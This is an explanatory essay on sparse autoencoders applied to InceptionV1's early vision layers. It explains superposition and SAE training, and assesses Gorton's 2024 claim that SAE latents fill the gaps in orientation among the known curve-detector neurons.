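# Whether sparse autoencoders find features that individual neurons miss in early vision layers

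## Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to try to split that activity into parts a person can understand. Most work with SAEs concerns language models. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied them to the first five layers of an image classifier, the part of it that people had examined most closely. Earlier researchers had studied those layers neuron by neuron and described, among much else, a family of neurons that respond to curves at different orientations. Gorton reported units that nobody had found by looking at single neurons, including curve detectors for orientations that the known family skips. It is still unclear how much such units reflect something the network represents and how much they reflect the way an SAE works.

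### The network

InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) is a convolutional neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) trained it on about 1.2 million labelled ImageNet images, and it set the state of the art in that year's ImageNet competition. Later classifiers perform better, but interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, still use InceptionV1 because it is small (around 10,000 neurons) and they already know a lot about it.

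A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, and a ReLU then sets negative results to zero. The outputs of one filter over all positions form a channel, and a "neuron" in this literature is one channel, read at one position. The layer mixed3b has 480 channels over a 28×28 grid of positions, so researchers speak of its 480 neurons, although a single image produces 376,320 values there. The 480 channel values at one position form an activation vector, so one image yields 784 vectors. An SAE processes each vector separately, without access to neighbouring positions.

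The five early layers hold 1,056 neurons between them.

| Layer | Filter | Grid | Neurons | What many of the neurons respond to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 112×112 | 64 | edges at a given angle, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 56×56 | 64 | edges, with less regard to exact position |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 56×56 | 192 | lines, tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | several | 28×28 | 256 | curves, small circles, fine texture beside coarse |
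| mixed3b | several | 28×28 | 480 | larger curves, spirals, object boundaries, fur |

The two "mixed" layers have several filter sizes because each runs four branches in parallel. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Multi-Branch Networks (GoogLeNet)*, three branches end in 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters, and the fourth takes the maximum over a 3×3 window before applying a 1×1 filter. The layer then concatenates the outputs along the channel dimension. In mixed3b the branches contribute 128, 192, 96 and 64 channels, in that order. A 5×5 filter covers a wider patch than a 1×1 filter, so different branches may detect different kinds of pattern. For instance, most of mixed3b's curve detectors are in the 5×5 branch. Gorton's main experiments on the mixed layers used only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b.

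### Why the single neuron came first

A layer's activation vector can be read along any direction, meaning any fixed weighted combination of neurons, as easily as one neuron at a time. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that features correspond to directions, but in practice they mostly studied individual neurons, and spent thousands of hours on them.

Individual neurons are a reasonable place to start looking for features in a convolutional layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain why by contrast with word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model encodes words. If one rotated all the embeddings and undid the rotation in the next set of weights, the model would produce the same outputs, but each coordinate would mean something different. The coordinates of an embedding are therefore arbitrary. In a convolutional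 layer, the ReLU acts on each channel separately, so a rotation before the ReLU changes the output. This makes the neurons special directions, which Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. Features are somewhat more likely to line up with these directions during training, but they aren't guaranteed to.

Many neurons in InceptionV1 seem to respond to one kind of image, but others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds. The standard example, from a later layer, is a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When Olah and colleagues generated images to excite this neuron, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Early layers have polysemantic neurons too. Gorton's example is neuron 44 of conv2d1, which earlier researchers had been unable to categorise. Other teams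 have also noticed neurons in other vision networks firing on unrelated concepts, and the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists Nguyen and colleagues (2016) and Mu and Andreas (2020) among them.

Polysemantic neurons make it hard to explain a network through its weights. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them separately.

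### Superposition

Olah and colleagues also suggested how such neurons arise. In mixed4c, some way past the five early layers, they found a neuron that responds to cars, with car windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no pure car neuron of that kind. Its weights spread the car signal over a number of neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Because the network already had a clean car signal, difficulty in telling cars from dogs is unlikely to explain the mixing. They named the arrangement superposition and guessed that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, later layers can still tell which is present.

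The superposition hypothesis is that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A space of *n* dimensions can have only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can have grows exponentially with *n*.

The smallest useful case has three features in two neurons, and it turned up in one of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained. The task was to pass ten artificial features through five neurons and recover them on the other side. The features differed in importance (errors on some cost more than errors on others), and the experimenters varied how often each feature was active. When features were active half the time or more, every neuron carried a single feature, which leaves at least five of the ten features out. When they were active between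 about 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features still had a neuron each, and the next three shared the remaining two. With rounded weights, and with features that are either absent (0) or present (1), the shared code looks like this:

| Feature present | Weights into neurons 1 and 2 | Activation vector after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| B | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
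| C | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Neuron 1 fires for A and for C. Neuron 2 fires for B and for C. Somebody who inspects them one by one finds two polysemantic neurons and no detector for C at all. Yet the three activation vectors point in three different directions, at 0, 90 and 45 degrees, and a later layer can separate them with the same weights, one bias and another ReLU. Write *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the two neurons:

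A = ReLU(*n*₁ − *n*₂)
B = ReLU(*n*₂ − *n*₁)
C = ReLU(*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 1)

For the vector (1, 1), these correctly give 0, 0 and 1, and they are also correct for the other two rows of the table. A lies exactly along the axis of neuron 1, but the value of neuron 1 doesn't measure A, because C raises it just as much. Telling A from C also requires the value of neuron 2.

The code fails when features occur together. If A and B are both present, their weights cancel, both neurons stay at zero, and the network loses both features. If A and C are both present, the vector is (2, 0) and A comes out at twice its true strength. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 5% of the cases in which any feature is present. If each is present half the time, the figure rises to 57%, and the code is nearly useless. This is why the emphasis is on *sparse*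 features, which are absent from most inputs. Most visual properties are sparse, since most positions in a photograph contain no curve and no dog's head.

Elhage and colleagues trace the trade-off to two terms in the training loss. For a purely linear network, where *W*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *I*ᵢ its importance, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

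The first sum falls when a feature gets a direction of full length. The second grows whenever two directions overlap. In the linear case, this growth always outweighs the gain from adding an extra feature, so a linear network keeps the most important features and drops the rest. But with a ReLU on the output, when only one feature is present, an overlap that would push another feature's read-out below zero adds no error, because the ReLU sets that read-out to zero. This is how A and B above work, with weights that point in opposite directions. A negative bias can also remove the effect of small positive overlaps by pushing the read-out below zero before the ReLU, as the −1 does in the formula for C.

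This shows that superposition can happen and would produce polysemantic neurons, but it is weaker evidence about any particular network. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over from their toy models to real networks. Polysemantic neurons also do not prove superposition. As *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes, Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise incidentally, from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activity, even when the network has no shortage of dimensions.

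The question is less settled for InceptionV1 than the car example might suggest. Elhage and colleagues cited the clean neurons of early InceptionV1 as an example of neurons without superposition, where one could list the features by listing the neurons. If that were true of the early layers as a whole, an SAE would add little there.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer does hold overlapping directions, researchers must find them from the activation vectors alone, without knowing in advance what they stand for. This approach goes back to sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field (1996, 1997) used to describe natural images as sums of a few elements from a large set. Yun and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of dictionary learning to language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in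 Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023) then used sparse autoencoders for the same purpose.

One begins by running many images through the finished network and storing activation vectors. The network's own weights stay fixed from then on, and only the SAE learns. For each activation vector *x*, an encoder computes a list of numbers *z*, usually much longer than *x*:

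*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *c*)

Each entry of *z* is a latent. It is a weighted sum of the neurons plus a bias, cut off at zero, so a latent is either silent or positive. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

*x̂* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Each latent has a fixed direction *d*ᵢ in the space of neurons, and these directions together form the dictionary. The sum weights each direction by its latent's activation. The constant *b* is the same for every input.

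Training adjusts *E*, *c*, *b* and the dictionary so as to lower this loss, averaged over the stored vectors:

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, and the sparsity weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. An SAE could halve this penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every latent and doubling the length of every direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* by defining each direction to have length 1. Gorton left the lengths free and scaled each activation by the length of its direction for the same purpose.

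The three-feature code shows the effect of the penalty. An SAE whose three latents have unit-length directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct the vector (1, 1) perfectly either with the first two latents at strength 1 each or with the third alone at strength 1.41. The total activity is 2 in the first case and 1.41 in the second, so the loss is lower when only the third latent is active. That latent therefore becomes a detector for C, a feature that no single neuron detected.

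The penalty also shrinks the latents' activations. If a vector of length *s* lies exactly along one latent's direction, the activation *z* that minimises (*s* − *z*)² + λ*z* is *s* − λ/2, or zero when *s* is smaller than λ/2. A larger λ therefore gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction, and it removes weak signals first. A very small λ gives a faithful reconstruction, but many latents may be active at once, and there is little reason to expect any of them to mean anything in particular.

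The other main setting is the width, the number of latents, which researchers often state as a multiple of the number of neurons. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a summary of work by Bricken and colleagues, reports more than 4,000 latents from a layer of 512 neurons. Gorton used twice as many latents as neurons in conv2d0, four times as many in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many in the two mixed layers, or 768 latents for the 96 channels of mixed3b's 5×5 branch. A dictionary that is too narrow must omit or merge some features. A wide one has spare latents, and training to minimize the loss puts them to use whether or not the network has more features.

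A common variant, TopK, keeps the *k* largest latents for each activation vector and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents directly, so the SAE needs no penalty on activity and no λ, but the experimenter still has to choose *k*.

### Latents and features

Gorton, like many others, calls the latents themselves "features". This is convenient, but it conflates two things that need separate evidence. Training an SAE is enough to produce latents, and anyone can look up their directions. A feature is a property of the image that the network represents, whether or not any method has found it, so calling a latent a feature makes a claim about the network.

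The claim is not fully precise, because there is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, any property that people understand, would exclude properties that a network has discovered but people have not. They lean, with reservations, towards the third, which is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Their example is curve detectors, which seem to appear in every sufficiently capable vision model. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and it is also hard to apply to a latent in one particular network of fixed size. But under all three definitions, whether something is a feature does not depend on the SAE.

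SAEs are also built on the assumption that each concept has a single direction. Bhalla and colleagues dispute this for concepts that vary continuously. Their evidence is that quantities such as age and temperature trace out curved shapes in a language model's activations. The orientation of a curve in an image also varies continuously, so their objection may apply to early vision layers too.

Even where features are single directions, a latent may represent two features occurring together rather than a feature of its own. Suppose a layer has two neurons and only two features, A on the first neuron and B on the second, whose activations simply add. When both are present, the activation vector is (1, 1). An SAE with a spare third latent can lower its loss by pointing that latent along the diagonal, which reduces the sparsity penalty for this vector from 2 to 1.41, as before. The dictionary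 is then the same as the one for the three-feature code, although this layer has no feature C, only A and B together. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so a low loss does not show whether the layer has a feature C.

With artificial data, experimenters can check whether an autoencoder has found the true features, because they created those features themselves. The interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes a test in which a one-layer autoencoder with a sparsity penalty recovered the features that had generated the data. The same check isn't possible for InceptionV1, because nobody has a list of its true features.

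## Curve detectors and what counts as a missed feature

In 2020, people compiled by hand the closest thing to a list of InceptionV1's early features. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, introduced a series of articles, and later that year the same six authors published a catalogue of every neuron in the five early layers and a long study of one family, the curve detectors of mixed3b. The curve detectors that Gorton called "missing" in 2024 were missing from this record. Whether they were also missing from the network depends on what "missing" means and on how well the neurons in that family cover the full circle of orientations.

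### The catalogue of neurons

The team sorted neurons into families whose members respond to the same pattern at different orientations or in different colours. For each neuron, they looked at images generated to excite it, photographs that excited it, its strongest weights from the previous layer and how the next layer used it. Automatic labels could be misleading. One existing method matched neuron 372 of mixed3b most closely with cats, although the neuron seems to respond to whiskers that point left. The team studied some neurons in enough depth to give them their own articles, but spent only a few minutes on many others.

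Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of the catalogue, reports that edge and colour-contrast detectors together make up 85% of conv2d0, which leaves about 10 of the 64 neurons outside both groups. Deeper layers have more groups. About a quarter of the neurons in conv2d2 are line detectors, and mixed3b has more than a dozen groups, as well as many neurons that the team could not describe simply. Some of these neurons seem to be partway to detecting an animal part but still respond to much else.

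The share of neurons left ungrouped only roughly measures how much people had failed to explain. A neuron in a named group may have a second role that nobody noticed in a few minutes, and a neuron outside every group may be easy to understand but unlike the others. The team thought that some families were probably real and that others were categories of convenience. They examined the curve family much more thoroughly, partly because researchers disagreed about whether neurons track meaningful properties of images at all. Curves are also easy to draw, which makes curve detectors easy to test.

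### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The curve detector family has ten neurons in mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Simpler curve neurons in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, but the ten in mixed3b do not.

To call these neurons curve detectors, the team had to show that curves themselves make them fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. They started with feature visualisation, which optimises an image to excite a given neuron. The result was always a curve, even when they added a term to the optimisation that rewarded variety. Because everything in such an image is there to raise the neuron's activation, this is good evidence that curves cause the firing. It is weaker evidence of how the neuron behaves on ordinary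 photographs, where it seldom fires so strongly.

For photographs, the team concentrated on neuron 379, which fires in about 11% of cases. It responds to curves, though a sceptic might call it a clock detector because many of the images that excite it most are of clocks. To find out which part of an image was responsible, the team multiplied the activations in mixed3a by their weights into neuron 379 and visualised the result, which showed that the curves excited it.

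Nick Cammarata, one of the team, also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, into four groups: curves at the neuron's orientation, imperfect versions of such curves, images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees away. The groups separated cleanly by activation, and the first group had the highest activations. But the neuron is inactive or barely active most of the time. When each activation level is weighted by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's total output.

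This leaves quite a lot of output to explain. The team attributed it to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire, and their visualisations revealed faint curves in images that Cammarata had sorted into other groups. I expect some of the remainder to be of this kind, but the visualisations come from the network's own activity, so they are weaker evidence than labels made without it. The hand-sorting also covers only one of the ten neurons. Olah and colleagues were careful not to rule out a rare second kind of stimulus that also makes a curve neuron fire.

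### The synthetic-curve test

Photographs are not labelled with the orientation and radius of their curves, so the team drew their own curves, varying both properties. They recorded each neuron's response in standard deviations above its average activation on the dataset, because raw activations have no natural unit and this scale shows how unusual a response is. Some of the simple drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above average.

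The strong responses form a rough triangle on a grid of orientation against curvature, because a neuron responds strongly to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter. This is because a tight arc turns through more orientations than a shallow one. At the extremes, a circle contains every curve orientation and a straight line contains none. Changing a curve's colour or filling in its shape made little difference to the responses.

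Angles were a harder test, since a neuron might respond to any shape that points the right way. When the team drew two straight lines meeting at a corner, the neuron responded if either line matched the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly if both did. The response grew as they rounded off the corner. So the neurons also respond to some other shapes, including straight edges in a narrow range of orientations, but they respond more strongly to curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues later set a small network's weights by hand in *Curve Circuits* (2021), producing artificial curve neurons that responded similarly to the drawings.

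The grid also has thin wisps, where a barely visible change to the drawing moves the response by several standard deviations. The team took this as a sign that the neurons are fragile. The sensitivity matters for the gaps, where responses are already weak.

The team reduced each neuron's grid to a radial tuning curve so they could compare a whole family at once. The angle around the plot is the orientation of the drawn curve, and the distance from the centre is the neuron's response. A well-tuned neuron's plot looks like a petal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) has since applied the same plot to curve detectors in a vision transformer, using the largest response at each angle over all image patches and curvatures.

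### Full coverage and gaps

According to the 2020 study, the curve detectors together span all orientations. However, its radial plot for mixed3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, which the team pointed out.

The two descriptions are compatible if spanning all orientations means that some neuron responds at each one, even weakly, and a gap means only that no neuron's response peaks there. The team checked the coverage by rotating photographs that excited one neuron. Its response fell away in a roughly bell-shaped bump, and as it stopped firing, another neuron started.

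The ten neurons each peak at a different orientation, and every other orientation lies between two peaks. If the peaks were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart, and probably nobody would speak of gaps. The spacing is uneven, and "gaps" has come to mean the wide intervals. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the neurons as covering the whole circle, but coarsely.

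The team also partly explained the gaps. Mixed3b contains "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations and help cover orientations that the ten curve detectors cover only sparsely. They aren't counted in the family because each prefers two orientations rather than one. Gorton writes that in several gaps no neuron responds to curves of that orientation. That seems too strong to me if it includes weak responses and double curve neurons, but it fairly describes where the clean, single-peaked detectors are.

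Other families of neurons have the same problem. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, again at various orientations. Any family that covers a continuous property with a few neurons will leave some values between the neurons' peak responses.

### Three senses of "missed"

If no neuron peaks at a particular curve orientation, someone who catalogues neurons by what each responds to most strongly will miss it, even though neurons that peak at nearby orientations may still respond to it quite reliably. An SAE can supply a latent that peaks there, as Gorton's did, but that latent may be either a separate feature or another value of a feature the neurons already covered.

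A feature can also be mixed into polysemantic neurons, as feature C was in the toy code of three features and two neurons. The double-curve neurons may be a real case. A double-curve neuron's activation alone does not show which of its two orientations is present, but the rest of the layer may. If an ordinary curve neuron close to one of the two orientations is also active, that orientation is more likely. An SAE may be able to give each orientation its own latent, and Gorton's SAE partly did so for one double-curve neuron. The unexplained neurons in the catalogue are an obvious place to look for more mixtures, though an unexplained neuron is not necessarily a mixture of features that people can describe.

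The last possibility is that the information cannot be read from the layer at all. If two curves at different orientations produce the same activation vector, an SAE must give both the same latents, and a wider dictionary or longer training would not help. No other method that starts from that vector can distinguish the curves either, and neither can the next layer of the network if that vector is its only input.

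An SAE can recover a feature that individual neurons miss only if no neuron peaks at that feature, or if the neurons that respond to it also respond to other features. If a latent responds differently to curves at 20 degrees and curves at 30, the neurons it is computed from must already respond differently to them, perhaps in a pattern across many neurons that nobody would notice by inspecting them one at a time. The latent expresses that difference as one number, which helps people understand the layer but doesn't add information.

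Gorton's main SAE for mixed3b takes input from only part of the layer, the 5×5 branch, at one position. Information absent there may be present in another branch or a few positions away, where the next layer can pick it up.

### Reading an orientation between two peaks

An idealised example shows how two neurons can represent an orientation at which neither of them peaks. Let one neuron's response to a curve at orientation θ be cos θ, with its peak at 0 degrees, and let the other's be cos(θ − 45°), with its peak at 45. Their sum is

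cos θ + cos(θ − 45°) = 1.85 cos(θ − 22.5°)

This has exactly the same shape as the original responses, but its peak is at 22.5 degrees. Unequal weights move the peak, so that weights of 0.57 and 0.17, for instance, put it at 10 degrees. A unit that takes input from these two neurons can therefore peak at any orientation between theirs. The ReLU does not change this, because both responses are positive throughout the interval.

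The network itself computes similar sums. An edge detector in conv2d0 responds only when the edge is at the right offset within its window. Neurons in conv2d1 add several of these detectors together, so they are less sensitive to the edge's position.

Cosine tuning is generous, though, since each neuron responds up to 90 degrees on either side of its peak. The bumps measured in 2020 were narrower and closer to a bell shape. For two identical bell curves of width σ (the standard deviation of the bell, in degrees), whose peaks are a distance *s* apart, the sum is

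exp(−θ²/2σ²) + exp(−(θ − *s*)²/2σ²)

At the midpoint, the slope of this sum is zero and its second derivative has the same sign as (*s*/2)² − σ². If *s* is less than 2σ, the sum curves downwards there and has a single central peak. If *s* is more than 2σ, the sum has two peaks with a dip at the midpoint. At exactly 2σ, it has a single, flat-topped peak.

Neuron 379 gives a rough estimate of how wide the real bumps are. Its activation before the ReLU is near zero for some curves about 45 degrees off its preferred orientation, and the most negative values come from curves further away. If a bell has fallen to between 10% and 1% of its height at 45 degrees, σ is between about 21 and 15 degrees, so 2σ is about 30 to 42 degrees. The neuron's bump is not an exact bell and is wider for tighter curves, but the estimate is good enough to compare with the average spacing of 36 degrees. Evenly spaced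 neighbours would be close to the limit at which their equal sum still has one peak, and the wide gaps are probably beyond it.

The following figures assume σ = 18 degrees and a peak response of 1 for each neuron. Removing one neuron from an evenly spaced ring of ten would leave a separation of 72 degrees between its two neighbors.

| Distance between peaks | Each neuron at the midpoint | Sum at the midpoint | Sum at either neuron's peak | Ratio of the two neurons 5° from the midpoint |
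|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 36° | 0.61 | 1.21 | 1.14 | 1.7 |
| 54° | 0.32 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 2.3 |
| 72° | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 3.0 |

In the last two rows, adding the neurons does not produce a detector for the orientation between them, because the sum is larger at either neuron's own peak. A latent that peaks in such a gap would have to draw on other neurons too, such as the double-curve ones. One could check this by looking at the latent's encoder weights.

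But the two neurons still carry the orientation, even where their sum has a dip. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their responses, then between the peaks

θ = *s*/2 − (σ²/*s*) ln(*n*₁/*n*₂)

The ratio of the two responses gives the orientation exactly, and it stays the same if a fainter curve shrinks both responses by the same factor. In the 72-degree gap, moving the curve 5 degrees from the midpoint makes one neuron three times as active as the other. Both responses are weak there compared with their peaks, but if the peaks are at 24 standard deviations, each response is still at roughly 3 at the midpoint. A response of that size would barely show on a radial plot scaled to the peaks.

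On the same rough figures, each neuron responds up to about 45 degrees from its peak, so a curve between two neighbouring peaks would activate neither neuron only if the peaks were more than 90 degrees apart. Across the circle, an average of two and a half of the ten neurons respond to a curve. The gaps in the plot are therefore much more likely to show where no neuron peaks than where the layer has no information about orientation.

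But the formula ignores noise, and the wisps in the synthetic test show that tiny changes to a curve can shift a response by several standard deviations. A shift of that size matters little at a peak of 24 but could obscure a signal of 3. A test of how reliably the neurons encode orientation inside a gap would need to hold the orientation fixed, vary the curve's radius, position and texture, and check whether the activation vectors for neighbouring orientations stay separate.

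## What a sparse autoencoder found in InceptionV1's early layers

At orientations where no curve neuron peaks, the activation vector may still encode the orientation, and an SAE could express it as a single number. Gorton tried this in a short paper for an ICML 2024 workshop. Gorton reports that SAEs trained on the early layers yield interpretable latents that are not visible from individual neurons, including curve detectors that fill gaps in the known family. Gorton also claims that some polysemantic neurons break up into simpler parts. The evidence is a set of examples, so it matters how Gorton trained the SAEs and chose the examples.

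### How Gorton trained the SAEs

Gorton trained one SAE for each of the five layers, with these default settings:

| Layer | Neurons the SAE reads | Latents | Sparsity weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | all 64 | 128 (2×) | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| conv2d1 | all 64 | 256 (4×) | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| conv2d2 | all 192 | 768 (4×) | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| mixed3a | 128 (3×3 branch) | 1,024 (8×) | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| mixed3b | 96 (5×5 branch) | 768 (8×) | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

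λ is 50 times smaller in conv2d0 than in conv2d1, but this doesn't mean that the penalty hardly mattered there. If all activations in a layer were ten times larger, the squared error would grow a hundredfold and the total activity only tenfold, so λ would have to be ten times larger to have the same effect. The values are comparable within a layer but not between layers. The average number of active latents per vector would be a better guide, together with the reconstruction error. The paper gives neither, so a reader can't tell how sparse each code is or how much of the layer's activity it leaves out.

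The paper doesn't explain its choice of dictionary widths either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that without suitable constraints and settings, latents may collapse, duplicate or absorb one another. If the latents of mixed3b look more specialised than those of conv2d1, mixed3b's wider dictionary is one possible reason.

The training data came from ImageNet, which InceptionV1 was also trained on. Gorton took the activation vectors at 10 positions in each image, shuffled them and trained on 5 billion vectors. The roughly 1.2 million images gave only about 12 million different vectors, so training repeated the set several hundred times (about 500, by Gorton's count). The set provides plenty of examples of curves. Neuron 379, which fires in about 11% of cases, would be active on more than a million of these vectors even in a random sample.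 But a pattern that occurs at one position in a million would turn up only about a dozen times, so devoting a latent to it would hardly lower an SAE's loss.

Most positions in a photograph produce small activations, particularly on plain backgrounds. To save computing time, Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations rather than uniformly. If one position in ten had an activation vector of length 10 and the others had vectors of length 1, the long vectors would make up 53% of the sample instead of 10%.

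An SAE trained on such a sample will reconstruct strong patterns better than weak ones. Curves in the gaps between the ten curve neurons' preferred orientations excite those neurons only weakly, so the sampling probably made latents for those curves less likely, unless other neurons respond strongly to them. The sampling also favours positions where several features occur together. Two perpendicular features of equal strength give a vector 1.41 times as long as either alone, so a position with both is 1.41 times as likely to be sampled. This slightly raises the risk that the SAE learns one latent for two separate features that often occur together.

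The most questionable choice is restricting the SAEs to one branch in each mixed layer. Gorton argued that with so few neurons available, a feature is probably in the branch whose filter size suits it best. This had some support for curves, because Voss and colleagues had reported in 2021 that curve detectors are concentrated in mixed3b's 5×5 branch. But that branch has only 96 of the layer's 480 channels, so an SAE trained on it cannot distinguish two patterns that differ only in the other 384.

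Features may be spread across a layer's branches. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) credits Gorton with noticing that superposition across branches is significant and that training a sparse autoencoder on the whole layer would be better.

It's unclear how much this affects the main results. An SAE on one branch can still produce a good curve detector if the part of the feature inside that branch is enough to identify it. However, the latent's direction is only part of the feature's direction, and two features that share that part would merge into one latent. A gap in the 5×5 branch may also be smaller in the layer as a whole.

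Gorton used a software library called Lucent, whose copy of InceptionV1 normalised activations slightly differently from the original. This changed the model's behaviour significantly and could cause problems for anyone who repeats the work. Gorton corrected the difference, so the neurons in the 2024 paper are the same as those in the 2020 catalogue.

### Latents and their nearest neurons

Gorton presents one latent from each layer beside the neuron most similar to it, with a generated image and a set of photographs for each. The photographs come from ten equal ranges of activation between zero and the maximum. This is better than showing only the strongest examples, because a unit that responds to one kind of thing at high activations may respond to many others at lower ones. Gorton judges all five latents quite interpretable across the range, and the neurons either polysemantic or only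 vaguely related to the latents.

The conv2d1 example is latent 196, which responds to brightness gradients, where an image gets steadily lighter in one direction. The neuron most involved in it is neuron 44, which the 2020 team could not categorise. According to Gorton, the SAE decomposes this neuron into latents for brightness gradients at various orientations, for colour contrast and for complex Gabor patterns (edges or stripes at a given angle, largely regardless of exact position).

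"Decomposes" has a precise meaning here. The SAE rebuilds the value of neuron *j* as

*x̂*ⱼ = *b*ⱼ + *z*₁*d*₁ⱼ + *z*₂*d*₂ⱼ + …

where *d*ᵢⱼ is neuron *j*'s entry in the direction of latent *i*. The latents with the largest entries are the neuron's parts. Such a sum exists for every neuron in every SAE, including a neuron with a single meaning, so having several parts isn't evidence that a neuron is polysemantic. The case for neuron 44 is better than that because its parts are different in kind, and because people had already tried to explain the neuron as a whole and failed.

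The mixed3b example is less clear. Latent 95 responds to boundaries between objects, and its largest weight comes from neuron 376, which also responds to boundaries but prefers those with fur on one side. Gorton reports that the SAE seems to split the neuron into a generic boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries at the same orientation. But a fur boundary is a kind of boundary, so neuron 376 may have a single response to boundaries that is stronger when there is fur.

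The two latents could also respond to fur boundaries in two ways. Both could be active, with the fur latent adding whatever is specific to fur. Or only the fur latent could be active, which would make latent 95 a detector for boundaries without fur rather than a generic boundary detector. The sparsity penalty favours the second possibility, because one latent along the combined direction needs less total activity than two latents along its parts. Photographs that activate latent 95 would not readily show which boundaries fail to activate it. Counting how often both latents are active at fur boundaries would be a direct check, but the paper does not include this count.

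It also doesn't report how many latents lack a close match among the neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a report first published in 2024 on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, found that for 82% of latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. The same measurement would be easy to make in InceptionV1, but it wouldn't settle whether the autoencoder finds features that individual neurons miss. A random direction in a layer with many neurons usually has no close match either, so a low correlation shows that a latent differs from the individual neurons, but not that it is a feature.

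### Curve latents in the gaps

Gorton tested the curve detectors with photographs and also repeated the 2020 team's test, which used drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some mixed3b latents respond almost exactly like known curve neurons. Others peak at orientations where no curve neuron does, filling several of the gaps in the radial plots. The figure shows a subset of the new detectors, and the paper doesn't give their total number.

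The latents that match known curve detectors are reassuring because the SAE's training didn't use people's labels for those neurons, but they are only a mild test of the method. Neuron 379 is already sparse, inactive about 89% of the time, so an SAE can achieve a low loss by copying it into a latent. The gap latents are more informative because the SAE had no single neuron to copy.

The plots need some care when one compares the sizes of petals. They measure each response in standard deviations of that neuron's or latent's own activation, and on this scale anything that fires rarely looks strong. Suppose a latent is silent except at a fraction *p* of positions, where it always has the same activation. Its peak then lies

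√((1 − *p*)/*p*)

standard deviations above its average. This is 3 for a latent that fires at 10% of positions and about 10 for one that fires at 1%, whatever the activation itself is. A new latent can therefore have a longer petal than the neuron next to it merely because it fires less often. The orientation of the peak doesn't depend on this scaling, so the plots are still good evidence that the new latents peak inside the gaps.

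The encoder weights would show which neurons each latent draws on, but Gorton doesn't report them for the new curve detectors. A latent that draws only on the two neighbouring curve neurons interpolates between known detectors. One that peaks in a wide gap between their preferred orientations needs input from other neurons too. If those include double-curve neurons, the SAE has separated a signal that was mixed with another one.

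The new latents have also had less scrutiny than the known curve neurons. The 2020 team sorted photographs by hand for neuron 379 and found that enough of its activity came from things other than curves to need explaining. Gorton reports no similar sorting for the gap latents. Their strong response to drawn curves makes it likely that they respond to real curves too, but it doesn't show how much of their activity on photographs comes from something else.

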